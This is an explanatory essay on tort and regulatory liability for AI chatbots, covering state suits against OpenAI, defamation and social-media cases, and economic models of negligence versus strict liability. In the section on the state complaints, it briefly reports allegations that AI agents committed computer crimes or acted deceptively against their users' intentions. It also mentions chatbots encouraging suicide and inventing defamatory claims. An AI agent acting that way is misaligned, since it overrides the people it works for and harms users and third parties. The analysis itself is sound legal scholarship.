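Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states filed separately but share lawyers and much of the text of their complaints.

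The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. They say its app's age ratings created a false appearance of safety, as did a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep.

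A state that sues a company for deception has to show that the company's own statements were misleading, not that anyone foresaw a particular chatbot answer. Because people at the company wrote and approved those statements, blame is easier to assign than in a suit over the chatbot's words. However, penalties in such cases generally go to the state, so they may do little for someone a chatbot has injured. They could also encourage companies to promise less instead of doing more. For example, a company could avoid breaking a pledge of computing power for safety research by never making one.

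The complaints also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The states allege that agents have committed computer crimes or acted deceptively or maliciously against their users' intentions. They rely on OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That count comes closest of any in these suits to the problem alignment researchers study, in which a system pursues something nobody asked for. It also concerns the company's own conduct, because people decide how to run a test even if they can't predict what the agent will do. As far as public reports show, no court has ruled on these allegations.

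### False statements about people

Defamation is the clearest example of an injury that may leave nobody liable. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) a Georgia court granted the company summary judgment, a ruling based on evidence and not only on allegations.

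The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and soon realized the story was false. It also found that Walters had suffered no loss and had not shown fault, even under the negligence standard that applies to private individuals. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew would sometimes make false statements. The court answered that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability, since every publisher knows it may make mistakes.

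Because Walters was a public figure, Supreme Court precedent required him to prove more than negligence: that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence about Walters before the journalist did, so nobody there could have known that it was false. Matthias's problem arises here because a chatbot's sentence has no human author whose state of mind a court can examine, as it can examine a reporter's or an editor's when a newspaper prints a lie.

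*Walters* is a weak example of injustice because the only person who read the false statement didn't believe it. The injustice would be clearer if a job applicant lost an offer because an employer asked a chatbot about her and received an invented criminal record. She might get nothing if the developer had tested its model carefully and warned users about mistakes. Enterprise liability would compensate her, but the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least where the statement concerns a public matter. A legislature might therefore be able to close this liability gap only in part.

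Fault becomes easier to prove after a complaint. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025, alleging that its chatbot kept linking him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol after he told the company this was false. Meta settled that August. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google the same year over an AI-generated search summary that allegedly said the state's attorney general was suing it. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result, the kind of evidence Walters lacked. Holding a company at fault only once it has notice of a falsehood gives it a reason to correct the falsehood, but leaves the first victim uncompensated.

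### K.G.M. v. Meta

Lawyers in the chatbot cases are watching the litigation over social media, where a jury has already reached a verdict. A young woman known in court as K.G.M. sued four companies for designing platforms that allegedly addict and harm children. Snap and TikTok settled shortly before the trial, according to the Associated Press's *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). The March 2026 verdict against the other two, Meta and YouTube, rested on negligence rather than product liability, so a plaintiff can win a case about the design of software even if the software isn't legally a product. Whether a chatbot is a product is therefore less decisive for the families suing OpenAI than the title of the coordinated cases suggests.

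A chatbot plaintiff would be better placed than K.G.M. in some respects. Much of what users see on Instagram comes from other users, whereas a chatbot's words come from the company's own model, so Section 230 should matter less. A complete transcript may also show what the chatbot told a person in the hours before an injury, while the effect of years of scrolling is harder to trace. But K.G.M. complained about features that people at the companies had deliberately built. Chatbot plaintiffs can make the same complaint about memory and human-like manners. They will have more trouble with behavior that appeared during training and that nobody chose.

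### A new ground for suit in California

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, gives people another way to sue operators of companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, follow a published procedure for conversations about suicide, and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and recover legal fees.

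SB 243 avoids several of the disputes in *Garcia*. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the chatbot is a product or persuade a jury about what a reasonable company would have done, because the legislature has already specified what operators must do. She still has to show that a violation caused her injury. An operator that follows every required procedure owes nothing under the statute even if its chatbot harms someone, so SB 243 isn't a form of enterprise liability. It also excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, probably including the pharmacy's.

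### Which rules the plaintiffs rely on

Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* lists eight claims in Garcia's complaint. Two of them, wrongful death and the loss of a child's companionship, determine which losses a family can recover. The other six concern the defendants' conduct: strict product liability, negligence, negligence per se, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. For this claim, Garcia cited a Florida law on simulated sex with minors, and the lawyers in the coordinated cases cite California's criminal laws on manslaughter and assisting suicide.

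| Suit | Main grounds | Decision by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Product liability, negligence, deceptive practices | Nearly all claims survived a motion to dismiss, then the parties settled |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | One judge is handling them together, with no reported ruling on the claims |
| *Lyons* | Product liability, negligence, unfair competition | The suit can continue alongside the state case |
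| Suits by the states | Deceptive practices, privacy | No reported ruling |
| *Walters* | Defamation | Summary judgment for OpenAI |
| *K.G.M.* (social media) | Negligence, after the judge dismissed the product claims | Jury verdict against Meta and YouTube |

None of these plaintiffs appears to have relied on full enterprise liability, which requires neither a defect nor carelessness. No court in these cases has applied it or held a company vicariously liable for its chatbot as if for an employee. Strict product liability comes closest to enterprise liability. The lack of enterprise liability claims is weak evidence about whether the rule is good. Legislatures created workers' compensation, and a lawyer has little reason to plead a rule that no statute or precedent supports.

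### What the companies say in their defense

So far the companies have mostly not argued that nobody could have predicted what their models would do, which would be a developer's natural defense if Matthias is right. OpenAI says that ChatGPT didn't cause Raine's death and repeatedly urged him to get help. Character Technologies pointed to its safety features, including measures to prevent "conversations about self-harm" (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI does say that it couldn't have foreseen Raine's use of the chatbot or the Florida gunman's plans, but these are claims about the user's behavior, not the model's. A manufacturer of kitchen knives could make the same argument, since it doesn't depend on the product being able to learn.

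Tactics may explain some of this. A company that told a jury it couldn't predict its own product would invite the question of why it released the product to children. California's AB 316 also now bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy. Models' unpredictability may still come up later, in the dispute over design. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know at a precise level why a model chooses certain words over others. A company could use this to argue that no engineer chose the behavior and that no alternative design would reliably have prevented it. The plaintiffs would respond with evidence from discovery about safeguards the company considered and rejected.

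The plaintiffs mostly describe people who are to blame in the ordinary way, such as managers who ignored warnings and rushed a release. If they prove this, these deaths will not be examples of a true responsibility gap. But lawyers choose cases they expect to win, so they have good reason to pass over injuries where the company did everything right. The court record is therefore a poor guide to how often such injuries happen.

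Settlements also leave questions about evidence unanswered. Garcia testified in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see her son's final messages because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets. She said her lawyers had reviewed them. The case settled four months later, so no one from the company had to explain the messages at a public trial.

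## What economic models predict about companies' precautions

Too few chatbot suits have reached a judgment to show whether liability makes companies more careful, but economic models offer predictions. They assume that a company adds up its costs and takes a precaution only if doing so saves it money. Ramakrishnan considers this assumption most realistic for sophisticated businesses.

Much of the theory comes from the economist Steven Shavell. His *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compared how well the two rules reduce accident losses. He deliberately left out the cost of running the legal system and the question of who should bear risk, so his comparison doesn't count the duplicate insurance that worries Geistfeld.

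### Precautions that courts can and can't see

Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The total cost to society is the spending on precautions plus the expected harm, or *x + p(x)h*. The best level of care, *x\**, minimizes this total. Some accidents usually still happen at *x\**, because spending another dollar on precautions would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

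Under strict liability, the company pays for its precautions and for every injury, so its cost is also *x + p(x)h* and it chooses *x\**. Now suppose the rule is negligence and courts define reasonable care as *x\**. A company that meets this standard pays only *x\**. A company that spends less pays *x + p(x)h*, which can't be lower than *x\* + p(x\*)h*, because *x\** gives the lowest total. Meeting the standard is cheaper, so the company again chooses *x\**. In this simple model both rules lead to the same precautions, but under negligence, people injured by a company that met the standard receive nothing.

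Strict liability and negligence create different incentives when courts have trouble seeing what a company did. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine the best level of care and how careful the company was. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that courts can't include a precaution in the standard of care if they can't observe it, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. People then have too little reason to take that precaution under negligence, but strict liability still gives them an incentive to take it.

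Suppose a chatbot causes $10 million in injuries a year. A visible safeguard costs $4 million a year and prevents $5 million in injuries. Research into why the model makes mistakes costs another $2 million and prevents another $3 million in injuries, but no court could tell whether the company had done it.

| Precautions (all figures in $ millions a year) | Injuries that remain | Total cost to society | Company's cost under strict liability | Company's cost under negligence |
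|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Safeguard | 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Safeguard and research | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Under strict liability, the company installs the safeguard and does the research, because each saves more in damages than it costs. Under negligence, it installs only the safeguard, because it then owes no damages and the $2 million research would save it nothing. Research into why a chatbot errs is close to what many alignment researchers do, so the economic model gives a reason to expect more of that work under strict liability.

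The assumption that no court could tell is a little extreme, because the injured customer's lawyers could use discovery to learn whether the developer had a research team and how much it spent. They would have much more trouble proving that the team should have studied drug interactions sooner, or that a better experiment would have found the cause.

Courts also make mistakes about precautions they can see. Shavell shows that a company unsure of passing the test for reasonable care tends to take more care than is worthwhile, because the excess protects it from a mistaken finding of negligence. Since nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a chatbot, companies might make their chatbots refuse harmless questions. But if courts predictably demand far too much care, a company will ignore their standard and pay damages instead.

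### When injured people don't sue

The case for strict liability in the example depends on every injured person collecting damages. If only one in four sues, the company pays $2.5 million a year without any precautions. The $4 million safeguard would save it only $1.25 million in damages, and the $2 million research would save only $750,000, so the company does neither. A negligence rule wouldn't lead the company to install the safeguard either, since paying $2.5 million in damages is cheaper.

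The standard remedy is to multiply the damages. If a company has to pay in only one case out of four, courts can restore its incentives by charging four times the harm in that case. If the probability of having to pay for a harm *h* is *q*, damages should be *h/q*. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual test is instead whether the conduct was outrageous. In Shavell's example, a company that dumps toxic waste at night should pay extra, but one that causes harm in a noticeable way should not.

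By this reasoning, the pharmacy customer has a better claim to multiplied damages than many families whose relatives died after long conversations with a chatbot. Few people would connect an internal bleed with a chatbot's answer, while a transcript full of talk about suicide is likely to lead to a suit. But to set the multiplier, a court would have to estimate how many injured people never sued. If it multiplied damages by four when half of the injured people sued, the company would pay twice the harm it caused and have reason to be too cautious.

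When half of the injured users sue and courts don't multiply damages, negligence does better than strict liability in the example. Under strict liability, the company doesn't install the $4 million safeguard because it saves only $2.5 million in damages. Under negligence, the company installs it because it owes $5 million without the safeguard, half of the $10 million in injuries, and nothing with it. This advantage depends on making a careless company pay for every injury that leads to a suit, including those the safeguard wouldn't have prevented. If courts charged it only for the injuries the safeguard would have prevented, installing it would save $2.5 million, as under strict liability. Shavell uses the broader measure because courts often can't tell which injuries proper care would have prevented.

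### How widely companies offer their chatbots

The number of injuries also depends on how much of a risky activity someone does, called the activity level. Shavell gives the example of a driver who always takes reasonable care. Under negligence, this driver never pays for injured pedestrians and may go for a drive on a whim, even though every extra mile puts someone at risk. Each trip costs the driver *x*, the cost of being careful, but costs society *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the driver pays the whole amount and so makes only trips worth at least that much to them.

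Suppose the chatbot in the example earns $7 million a year before the company pays for precautions or injuries, and that these earnings equal its full value to users. Under negligence, the company spends $4 million on the safeguard and keeps $3 million, but other people bear $5 million of injuries, so the service does more harm than good. Under strict liability, precautions and damages would cost the company at least $8 million, so it would close the service. But if the chatbot were worth $9 million to users and the company could charge them only $7 million, closing it would be a mistake. Ramakrishnan's objection that a company would suppress useful answers rests on this possibility.

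For sellers, Shavell's conclusion depends on who is hurt. If taxis injure pedestrians, careful taxi companies owe nothing under negligence. Fares are therefore too low, and people take too many taxis. If restaurants poison their own customers, the result depends on what the customers know:

- If they know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the dirty ones, and liability is unnecessary.
- If they know only the average risk, no restaurant can attract customers by being cleaner. Either liability rule solves the problem.
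- If they misjudge even the average risk, only strict liability leads them to buy the right number of meals, because the price then includes the cost of the remaining poisonings.

A pharmacy customer who doesn't know how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers is like the diners who misjudge the risk, and also fits Logue's condition that consumers don't respond to the risk. A bystander attacked by a deluded user is like the pedestrian, because his own choice of chatbot couldn't have protected him. Shavell makes an exception for losses that money can't compensate for. Diners who underestimate a risk of death will still eat out too often under strict liability, since nobody can compensate them for dying. This exception matters for chatbots because many of the suits concern deaths.

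Strict liability also has a drawback when the victims' own activity affects the risk of harm. If the maker of a power mower pays for every accident in which the user was careful, the user has no financial reason to mow less often. Similarly, someone certain of compensation might consult a chatbot about every pill. This seems a minor problem for physical injuries, which people want to avoid even if they will be compensated.

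### Weil's argument about activity levels, and Ramakrishnan's reply

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applies the activity-level argument to the most advanced AI systems. He argues that courts in negligence suits consider what extra precautions a company could have taken. If an injury comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", no such precaution exists, so the company could release the model and owe nothing to the people it injures. Strict liability would make the company consider whether to release the model at all.

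Ramakrishnan quotes this passage and thinks it misdescribes negligence law. It can be careless to release a model at all if it poses a substantial risk that nobody can reduce. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company violates its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case, a judge said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Courts do refuse to ask whether a driver should have taken a shorter route, but Ramakrishnan attributes this partly to social norms that accept ordinary driving. He doubts that any similar norm permits releasing a dangerous AI system, and he thinks a developer that told a jury it couldn't make its model safer would invite punitive damages.

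He is probably right about a model that is plainly too dangerous to release. But his examples concern whether to do something at all, and Shavell's argument also covers how much of it to do. A jury is unlikely to find a pharmacy chain careless for offering its chatbot to two million customers instead of one million, though that would roughly double the expected injuries. His reply also doesn't help with precautions that courts can't see. Strict liability still has an advantage on both points, even if negligence law is less limited than Weil suggests.

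Weil would base strict liability on the existing doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting or keeping a pet tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a Noema article for general readers, Weil urges courts to apply that doctrine to the creation of powerful systems that nobody understands.

Courts generally apply this doctrine only to activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell (2018) opposes this limit in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, but while it lasts, Weil's argument gets weaker as more companies build powerful models. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have also usually applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. He also finds it hard to define which models would qualify. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether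 one that finds flaws in complicated software, or in simple software, is too. To draw the line, courts would have to weigh risks against benefits, which they already do under negligence.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Economists call the resulting loss of deterrence the judgment-proof problem. Someone in this position also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because 70% of the premium for a $100,000 policy would cover losses they would otherwise never have to pay.

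Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, where taking care frees a company from liability altogether. Under strict liability, care only makes an accident less likely. Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for catastrophes. He imagines a developer that has less than $1 trillion and can release a model in either of two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to prefer the safer release if the other is more profitable.

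In a more detailed example, Ramakrishnan supposes that the developer has $5 billion in assets and that its model could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. A $50 million regime cuts it to 0.5%, and a $200 million regime to 0.1%. The table shows the resulting calculations, which ignore the small amount by which safety spending reduces the developer's assets.

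| Safety regime (costs in $ millions) | Risk of disaster | Average cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require the $50 million regime | Under negligence, if courts require the $200 million regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $10 million | 1% | 2,010 | **60** | 60 | **60** |
| $50 million | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | **50** | 75 |
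| $200 million | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

The $200 million regime is by far the best for society. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the $10 million regime, which costs it $60 million on average ($10 million for safety plus a 1% chance of losing $5 billion). Under negligence, it chooses the $50 million regime if courts require that one. If courts require the $200 million regime, it chooses the $10 million one instead.

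Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive regimes, and that the strength of this incentive depends on how closely courts' standard of reasonable care tracks reductions in risk. His figures support this for the $50 million regime but not for the $200 million one. With no precautions, the developer has a 2% chance of losing $5 billion, which is an expected loss of $100 million. The threat of a suit after the disaster therefore can't make it worth spending $200 million, whichever rule the court applies.

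The incentive to adopt the $50 million regime is also fragile. If the developer expects a jury to condemn the $10 million regime but is unsure about the $50 million one, the extra spending pays off only if it gives the developer a better than 60% chance of being excused. Victims would also have trouble proving causation. The $50 million regime would prevent only half of the disasters that happen under the $10 million regime, so they couldn't show that the lack of extra precautions more likely than not caused their harm. They would need a court willing to relax that requirement, as Judge Calabresi did.

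Besides his argument from averages, Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection from ruin. This probably has some influence in a real company, though under strict liability the lawyers could still say that testing makes the ruinous event less likely.

A richer developer would take more precautions under either rule. If courts required the $200 million regime, a developer with more than $30 billion would adopt it under negligence, while under strict liability it would need more than $37.5 billion. So negligence has the advantage that Shavell's model predicts, but in this example only within that narrow range of wealth, and only if courts set the right standard. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) disputes the usual view that insolvency is less of a problem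 under negligence. Negligence can do worse, for example, if courts set the standard too low. A developer with $10 billion would choose the $50 million regime under strict liability, but under negligence it would choose the $10 million regime if courts accepted that as enough.

Shavell discusses other remedies that work before a disaster: direct regulation, criminal penalties, minimum assets for anyone who wants to carry on the activity, compulsory insurance, and a tax equal to the expected harm. Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can observe their precautions. In Ramakrishnan's example, the tax would be $2 billion under the $10 million regime but $200 million under the $200 million regime. The developer could afford either and would choose the safest regime. However, officials would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk of something that has never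 happened, which would be difficult.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He proposes making companies pay in advance through punitive damages in smaller cases, which would "pull forward" the liability that a catastrophe would leave unpaid. The smaller case is usually a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but could have ended much worse.

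Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer uses the $10 million regime, and the flaw behind the possible disaster has a 50% chance of first causing a small incident, such as a break-in at one company's network. The developer could pay only $5 billion of the disaster's $200 billion in harm, so a 1% risk of disaster leaves an expected $1.95 billion unpaid. A court could make the developer face that amount on average by adding $3.9 billion in punitive damages for the small incident. If the $200 million regime made both events ten times less likely, it would save the developer about $1.75 billion in expected punitive damages, far more than the regime costs.

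The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If the small incident had only a 10% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $19.5 billion, which the developer doesn't have. Weil acknowledges that the plan does little about disasters without likelier, smaller precursors, and is unsure whether any politically viable policy would do more.

Weil also concedes that companies might eliminate the warning incidents without much reducing the catastrophic risk. For instance, a developer could train its model not to break into small networks but leave it capable of attacking a power grid. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. This condition is sensible, but to apply it, a court would need to understand the model well, and it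 would still have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, says courts or legislatures would have to change current law's limits on punitive damages and its requirement to prove negligence. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil combined strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance would help pay the $19.5 billion award if an insurer were willing to sell that coverage.

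### Whether liability discourages testing and disclosure

The models described so far assume that a precaution changes only the number of injuries. Testing also produces evidence, which is why Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits will discourage companies from testing. The evidence can show that a company knew of a risk, help injured people prove that its product caused their injuries, and lead to punitive damages. A company that does test may still prefer to keep the results to itself.

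To include this effect in the earlier example, suppose the company already has the visible safeguard, which leaves $5 million of injuries a year, and that under strict liability three-quarters of injured people can prove the chatbot was the cause. The company pays $3.75 million in damages. The $2 million research would reduce injuries to $2 million and damages to $1.5 million, for a total of $3.5 million, so the company would save money by doing it. But if the findings also allowed all the remaining victims to prove their cases, damages would be $2 million and the total $4 million. The company would then save money by not doing the research, even though the research would have prevented $3 million of injuries.

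Strict liability removes part of the problem, because the victim doesn't need evidence that the company was careless. Ramakrishnan replies that evidence of fault would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. He also thinks strict liability could make the problem worse, since each piece of evidence about causation would expose the company to more liability. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, the victims may never find out which model the criminal used. The developer therefore gains by choosing the more dangerous release under strict liability. It has the same temptation under negligence, but a jury might consider the release itself careless.

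That last point holds only if victims can identify the model, because otherwise they don't know which developer to sue. But negligence has one advantage here, because a court can treat a failure to test as careless, whereas under strict liability that failure doesn't affect whether the company owes compensation. Neither rule gives companies much reason to publish bad results. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation, with government bodies or independent experts making sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

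The design of punitive damages also affects whether companies disclose incidents. Polinsky and Shavell's principle would reward disclosure, because a company that reported its own incident hadn't escaped detection and so should pay no multiple, while one that hid the incident should pay a large one. Weil's extra damages, however, depend on how bad the disaster could have been, so a developer that reported a near miss could owe billions for it. A legislature that adopted his plan would probably need to give a large discount to companies that come forward.

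### What carries over to vicarious and product liability

Enterprise liability fits the strict liability model most closely, so the model's predictions about unseen research and activity levels apply to it directly. Under vicarious liability, a company also gains from research that makes careless answers rarer, even if no court could observe that research. But it doesn't pay for injuries that follow from reasonable answers, so it still has too little reason to limit the service. If courts used a statistical baseline, the company would also lose its incentive to do research once its chatbot made slightly fewer mistakes than pharmacists.

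Shavell's two main reasons for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs are that employers often know more about reducing the risk and that employees often can't afford the damages. Both reasons apply strongly to a chatbot, which owns nothing and can't respond to the threat of a suit. But under strict liability, dividing the damages between the chain and the developer would weaken both companies' incentives, as with Chan's common enterprise. Shavell shows that a negligence rule avoids this problem. Either company would owe the full amount if it alone were careless, so both would take the precautions that courts can see.

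The predictions for product liability depend on the test courts use. The risk-utility test works much like negligence, so it should encourage visible features, such as a lookup of drug labels, more than research or a smaller service. Experts can make some hidden research visible by rerunning conversations on a safer model, but only after somebody has built one. The consumer-expectations test is closer to strict liability. None of these rules solves the judgment-proof problem, since a developer with $5 billion can't pay $200 billion in damages.

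## What liability did to safety in other industries

The economic models predict that companies take more precautions when they have to pay for injuries, and that strict liability encourages even the precautions courts can't see. These predictions are hard to test because governments rarely change a liability rule while everything else stays the same. The closest tests come from American workplaces, where states replaced negligence with something close to enterprise liability, and from a few products whose makers faced a sharp rise or fall in lawsuits.

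### Workers' compensation in factories and coal mines

Workers' compensation made deaths at work much more expensive for employers. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor 2000) reports that the family of a worker killed on the job had previously received about half a year's earnings on average, because many families got nothing. Under the new laws, families in most states could expect between two and eight years' earnings. If liability affects safety, a change this large should have measurably changed the number of deaths.

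Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that workplace fatality rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. They combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths by occupation, and examined how fatality rates varied with benefits. But every state had workers' compensation by 1982, so they had to extrapolate from differences in benefits to a country with no benefits at all.

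The years when states first adopted workers' compensation laws allow a more direct comparison, and in coal mining the laws had the opposite effect. Price Fishback compared the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that death rates were 28% higher under workers' compensation, after allowing for safety regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and the number of days the mines were open. Buffum, using a slightly different sample, found an increase of 19%.

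Fishback and Kantor attribute the increase to the way miners worked. Employers paid them by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof earned less that day. Under negligence law, he knew he would probably get nothing if his own carelessness brought the roof down. Once compensation was almost certain, he could work faster and take more risks. Economists use the term moral hazard for people taking less care when someone else bears the cost. Paying the claims was cheaper for the employer than hiring supervisors to check every miner's room constantly. Fishback and Kantor can't completely rule out the possibility that the increase came from mines reporting deaths more fully under the new laws.

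Factories seem to have become safer. Chelius studied deaths from machinery in 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that workers' compensation reduced them. When Buffum reanalyzed the same data in other ways, he found a smaller reduction that could have been due to chance. He also found that railroad accidents fell after a 1906 federal law took away some of the railroads' defenses against injured workers. Factory owners could put safety guards near blades, and a foreman could talk to 60 men in two hours, while visiting 60 miners took a whole day.

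These results are consistent with each other if liability reduces accidents that the company can prevent cheaply but can increase accidents that only the injured person can prevent cheaply. This is Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider. But Fishback and Kantor offered this explanation after seeing the results, so the evidence suggests it without really testing it.

The pharmacy's chatbot is more like the factory than the mine. A miner could see that the roof needed a prop, but a customer can't see that the chatbot's answer is wrong. The pharmacy chain can have the chatbot look up drug labels, much as a factory owner can add a guard to a machine. The mine is a better comparison for a business that lets an AI agent pay its bills and doesn't check the payments because checking takes time. If the developer had to cover every loss, the business would have even less reason to check.

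### Cars, vaccines and small aircraft

The evidence on product liability is less encouraging. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that the law deserves credit only for the safety it adds to what customers and regulators already demand. They also estimate that it costs more than a dollar in legal expenses to get a dollar to an injured person. They reviewed studies of three products whose makers faced far more litigation from the 1970s to the 1980s:

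| Product | Growth in liability | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | The industry's costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | Suits increased between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| Vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Suits rose from about 2 a year to 217 | Manufacturers kept selling essentially the same vaccine |

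Much else changed in those decades, so trends like these can't isolate the effect of liability. John Graham, who did the study of cars, also examined five safety problems in detail, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, which could explode in a crash. He concluded that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to damage to their reputations. Liability was never necessary for an improvement, but it sometimes seemed to speed one up.

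In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) object that these studies compare modern product liability with the earlier negligence rule, so they can't show what manufacturers would do if nobody could sue them. They also think that planes and vaccines are unusual products, and that lawsuits often uncover the dangers that reporters and regulators then act on. They cite a 1983 study, based on interviews with executives of large companies, which found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did. It also found that the law often gave manufacturers no clear idea of what to change.

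In their reply, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) say that they never proposed abolishing product liability for all widely sold products. They also point out that their critics cite no study in which it reduced accidents. They argue that if the negligence rule made manufacturers take the precautions courts could see, the stricter rule should have made them take others too. For example, a court might not know that glass bottles must be cooled at the right speed so that they don't crack later. Accidents should then have fallen further, but the studies don't show that they did.

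This counts against the prediction that strict liability encourages unseen precautions. But the prediction applies to rules that really are strict, and the rule for design defects is close to negligence. The Pinto's fuel tank was a design defect, unlike a cracked bottle, which is a manufacturing defect. If courts judged car designs much as they had before, manufacturers had little new reason to do hidden research, and the lack of an effect is unsurprising.

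Polinsky and Shavell's skepticism applies less to chatbots than to aircraft. People who buy a plane have good reason to study its safety record, and federal regulators certify its design. A pharmacy customer can't compare chatbots' records on drug interactions, and no American agency certifies chatbots similarly. Polinsky and Shavell also consider the case for liability stronger when a company injures strangers, who can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. But newspapers report widely on deaths linked to chatbots, so a developer's concern for its reputation may already give it a strong reason to prevent such deaths, though it gives much less reason to prevent an internal bleed that nobody connects with a chatbot.

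### Pilots who lost the right to sue

Logue's case for enterprise liability largely denies that liability affects how users behave, and a 1994 federal law provides an unusually clean test of this. The law protects manufacturers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane is 18 years old. By then the manufacturer can do little to change the plane, so if accidents become rarer when the protection begins, owners and pilots are probably the reason.

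Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. Each year about 7 planes in 1,000 had an accident. After the law passed, this rate fell by about 11% for planes that had lost coverage, after adjusting for age, model and general trends. A second analysis, of planes that turned 18 after 1994, produced almost the same figure. When they ran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no such drop. The final version of the study put the reduction at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

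Owners and pilots also retired more old planes and flew much less at night. Helland and Tabarrok had records of other precautions only for planes that had crashed, and those records underrepresent careful pilots, who crash less. They therefore looked at crashes that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which can cause careful and careless pilots alike to crash. In those crashes, pilots of planes without coverage were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

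Some of the results are uncertain. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 found an effect in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. When Helland and Tabarrok separated minor accidents from major ones, only the minor ones fell, and by nearly 100%, which they consider too large. If major accidents didn't fall, their estimate that the law would prevent about 58 deaths a year is probably much too high.

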